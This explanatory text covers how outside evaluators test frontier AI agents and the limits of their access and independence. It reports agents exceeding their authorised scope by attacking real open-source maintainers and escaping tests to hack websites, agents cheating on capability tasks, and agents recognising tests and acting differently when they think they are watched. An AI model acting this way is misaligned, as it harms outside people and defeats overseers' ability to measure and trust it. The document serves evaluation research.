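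Once the developers know about a failure, the query that exposed it is no longer a hidden test, but the verifiers can model new tests on it. After the heart-failure query, they might prepare undisclosed questions about diabetes, kidney disease and other conditions whose codes had recently changed. The agent's answers would show whether the developers had corrected only the heart-failure codes or had arranged for every code list to stay up to date.

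Keeping the original failure from the developers would preserve it as a hidden test, but users would go on getting wrong answers. It makes more sense to report the failure immediately and write new hidden tests to replace it.

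## Reports by outside evaluators of frontier AI agents

Some AI companies let outsiders test their most capable language models, known as frontier models, before release. Two prominent outside evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Both publish reports, so readers can sometimes compare their findings with a company's own findings about the same agent. The two sides usually ask different questions under different conditions, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments.

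### Opposite rankings of the same two models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one internal simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and similar credentials.

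AISI's researchers ranked the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a hard cybersecurity exercise. The instructions name the networks it may attack, its earlier attempts have failed, and somebody appears to have left the internet connected by accident. The researchers measured how often the agent turned to a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. A second language model simulated every website and tool, so the agent could not reach anything real.

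The evaluators ran each scenario five times. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, and Sol did so in 6%. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so, but it was tested in fewer runs.

Both rankings can be right. Suppose that one task in 10,000 in OpenAI's simulation resembled AISI's scenarios. The simulation would then contain five or six such tasks, and the expected number of attacks would be

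$$5.4 \times 0.29 \approx 1.6 \text{ for Astra} \qquad 5.4 \times 0.06 \approx 0.3 \text{ for Sol}$$

That difference would be easy to miss among 34 and 73 flags. Similarly, the delivery vehicle's weakness near obstacles did not show in its developers' averages.

AISI's rate does not predict behaviour in ordinary use either. Souly and colleagues switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, and they think the filters would have stopped much of it. They also designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and included ten that had provoked it most often from Astra in early testing. Those ten do not explain the result, because although Astra attacked in 26 of the 50 runs of those scenarios, it still attacked at a rate of roughly 27% in the other 90.

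In a variant of those ten scenarios, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. A developer can act on such a finding because it identifies a condition that changes the agent's behaviour.

Outside evaluators and companies do not always include comparisons of this kind. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI researchers criticised many tests of deceptive behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one test, Anthropic's researchers closed off an agent's harmless options one by one until blackmail was the best remaining way to reach its goal. They defended this as a way to find out what a model can do, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do it.

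Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, according to the card's change log. Testing a model with tests built after training gives developers part of the benefit of a hidden test, because training cannot have fitted the model to a test that did not yet exist. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

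### How to score an agent that cheats

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to measure its ability, not its obedience. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that person's time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

Sol's time horizon was hard to calculate because METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested the same way. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate, and therefore whether its horizon is above or below 16 hours, depends on how the tester treats the four attempts where it cheated. The table shows this invented example beside METR's results for Sol, as R&D World reports them.

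| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits a customer who wants the work done, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate therefore runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

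An evaluator who missed all the cheating would have reported the highest figure without a warning. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, which can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the finished program. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

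### Rivals and government testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. Each company ran its own safety tests through the other's API, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting some attempts to persuade them to break their rules. Anthropic's models also declined to answer many factual questions rather than risk a mistake.

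A rival does not depend on the developer for money, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Each company had also designed its tests for its own models, so a poor score could reflect an unfamiliar set-up. The exchange shows that a company can let outsiders run their own tests on its model without revealing the model's internal workings. The models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

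That same summer, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They first thought attackers could not exploit the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with a method of misleading the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The team knew both conventional security and the weaknesses of agents, and early access had helped it understand the product's architecture. This result supports using testers with different expertise and giving them access. OpenAI's own testers might have found the same attack if they had had both.

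### A test that reached real people

AISI based its supply-chain scenarios on incidents in which tests of agents had affected outsiders, including one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks so that AISI could compare a new network with an existing one. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

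In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of resulting harm.

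Both of Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the counts imply that one of 35 runs with Sol went wrong (3%), compared with nine of 43 with Mythos 5 (21%). A standard confidence interval would understate the uncertainty in these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents used them.

AISI accepts that its choices contributed. Nobody monitored the agents' actions in real time. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. As OpenAI notes, the task prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. But AISI had not told them to leave people on the internet alone, because it had not seen a need to. This omission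 was a requirement gap, a term that Lorica takes from Stoica and his colleagues.

Companies' tests caused similar trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in tests that a single partner had built for it. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the hacking attempts two outside testers disclosed on 4 August compromised other organisations' systems.

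These events show that an evaluator's equipment needs checking as carefully as the agent. AISI has arranged for METR to review its July incident. The events do not show that released products behave the same way. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT.

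AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun to introduce live monitoring. In its newest test, reported on 2 December in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), agents had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that all the runs took place with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while Sol never succeeded.

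Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate above about 78% on this network. But the network had no real users, cloud services or security staff, and another set-up error let the models start with more access than AISI had intended. A British cybersecurity official quoted by Help Net Security also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

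### Agents that recognise a test

Simulating the outside world protects real people, but an agent may notice the simulation. AISI's follow-up to the July incident shows how this complicates the results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave eight models the same kind of simulated scenarios as in the September test. They recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

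| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look far safer. But they also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models' reasoning did so much more frequently. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be its attack rates when it does and does not. The evaluator observes

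$$r = a\,r_1 + (1 - a)\,r_2$$

If a model recognises the test in 90% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but attacks in 10% of the others, its observed attack rate is 1%. A model that attacks in 1% of runs whether or not it recognises the test would produce the same figure, but would attack a tenth as often in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

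Recognizing a test can also raise the attack rate, because an agent may attack more freely when it believes its targets are imaginary. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The overall attack rate could be 32% whether the model attacked in none of the other 11% of runs or in all of them. Reporting the rate separately for the two groups would help, but only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's choices.

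Agents sometimes wrongly conclude that a situation is simulated. Souly and colleagues found a run in which Astra's reasoning treated a 64-character code as fake because it supposedly had only 63 characters. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and went on attacking them. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test can do damage that a well-behaved agent would avoid, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

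They also replayed the July attack with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks often continue from a written summary of their earlier work, and the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

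Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. A test that only questions an agent about its conduct could therefore pass an agent that behaves badly while carrying out tasks. The researchers left Astra out of this experiment because its reasoning too often identified the scenario as a simulation.

### How much outsiders should see

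*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators learn too little by sending a system inputs and reading its outputs. It calls for letting them examine and modify the network's internal numbers, which permits stronger attacks and closer study of why a model acts as it does. It also calls for giving them related material, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

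In AISI's investigation of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have analysed it without the models' chains of thought. They suspect that training which rewards completing tasks encouraged the models' behaviour, but call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about the training. They also worked with Anthropic, where a few researchers could read the unredacted transcripts.

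METR has gradually gained more access. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

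On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working at the company as embedded evaluators. The French technology site Clubic reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Clubic adds that the evaluators cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the architecture of the models, because they may also work for other companies.

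METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practice, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. This is a clear improvement over METR's earlier assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, although METR approved the final text.

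Only METR has this level of access so far. Anthropic's lowest tier permits targeted investigations, and evaluators can publish only if the company agrees. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, is in this lowest tier. The middle tier gives wider access and freedom to publish, subject to the same redactions.

Six people can also review only a limited amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision. The criticism is fair if people treat METR's work as an audit of the entire company. A small team could still investigate a few serious questions well if it chooses them itself and reports what it did not examine.

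### Money, time and a fresh view

Close access raises the fear of capture, in which evaluators come to protect the company they are supposed to examine. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which Anthropic pays for directly. The two companies already had a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

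Accenture does not meet that standard, because it could lose both the evaluation contract and part of its consulting business if it wrote a harsh report. The companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic has defended paying Accenture by citing the urgency of the work, and says governments or a pooled fund should eventually pay instead.

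METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC (2026) reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it uses companies' models without paying for all the computing power, and has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, also question its independence because METR and Anthropic both have roots in the AI safety movement. Shared assumptions could lead both to overlook the same risk, even with no money involved.

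Embedded evaluators who read a company's risk reports every day may also lose perspective and come to accept its list of risks, much as Sion and April's verifier overlooked gaps in the specification when it had the code from the start. METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of the organisation, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work. This separation is meant to protect confidentiality, but it also means that other METR researchers could test the same model without having absorbed the company's view of it.

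Shortage of time may matter as much as money. According to NPR, SecureBio had agreed on five working days to evaluate Astra before release but received four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard for such work says that 20 working days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power.

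### Access without revealing the tests

Evaluators with close access to a company can still keep their tests secret. An embedded team could write its first scenarios before it reads the company's test plan, add others after reading the training logs, and keep some back for the next version of the agent.

Keeping a test scenario secret takes some effort when the agent runs on the developer's computers, because an evaluator who sends the scenario to the company's server also gives the company a copy, which could end up in later training data. The company would have to agree not to read or keep these records, or provide a separate system that its developers cannot open. For METR's team, which uses Anthropic's equipment, the same protection would have to cover its notes and test files. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers on each side read the unredacted July transcripts, so such limits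 are workable.

Publishing test scenarios also makes them less useful for later evaluations. Souly and colleagues printed the starting situations of five of their 100 scenarios, which lets readers judge whether the instructions were fair. But developers could train a model on those five and, since the general idea is public, on others like them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI making the related point that tests based on past incidents are valuable, but evaluators also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

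### OpenAI's plans and the law

OpenAI has also promised to embed outside assessors. CNBC reports that in October the company said in a public post that it was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks. Around the same time, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

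No embedded team appears to have published findings by early December 2026, when METR's team had been at Anthropic for about seven weeks. Until such reports appear, the arrangement can be judged mainly by its terms, which depend on Anthropic's consent.

In September, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, provides for independent verification organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped to draft the bill, promotes a model in which the government would license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive argues that without public oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will have a reason to approve whatever they see.

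In September, California's governor signed two laws, both supported by OpenAI and Anthropic. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. The register can help a company find a qualified auditor, but it does not by itself require the company to hire one or to give the auditor more than four days to do the work.
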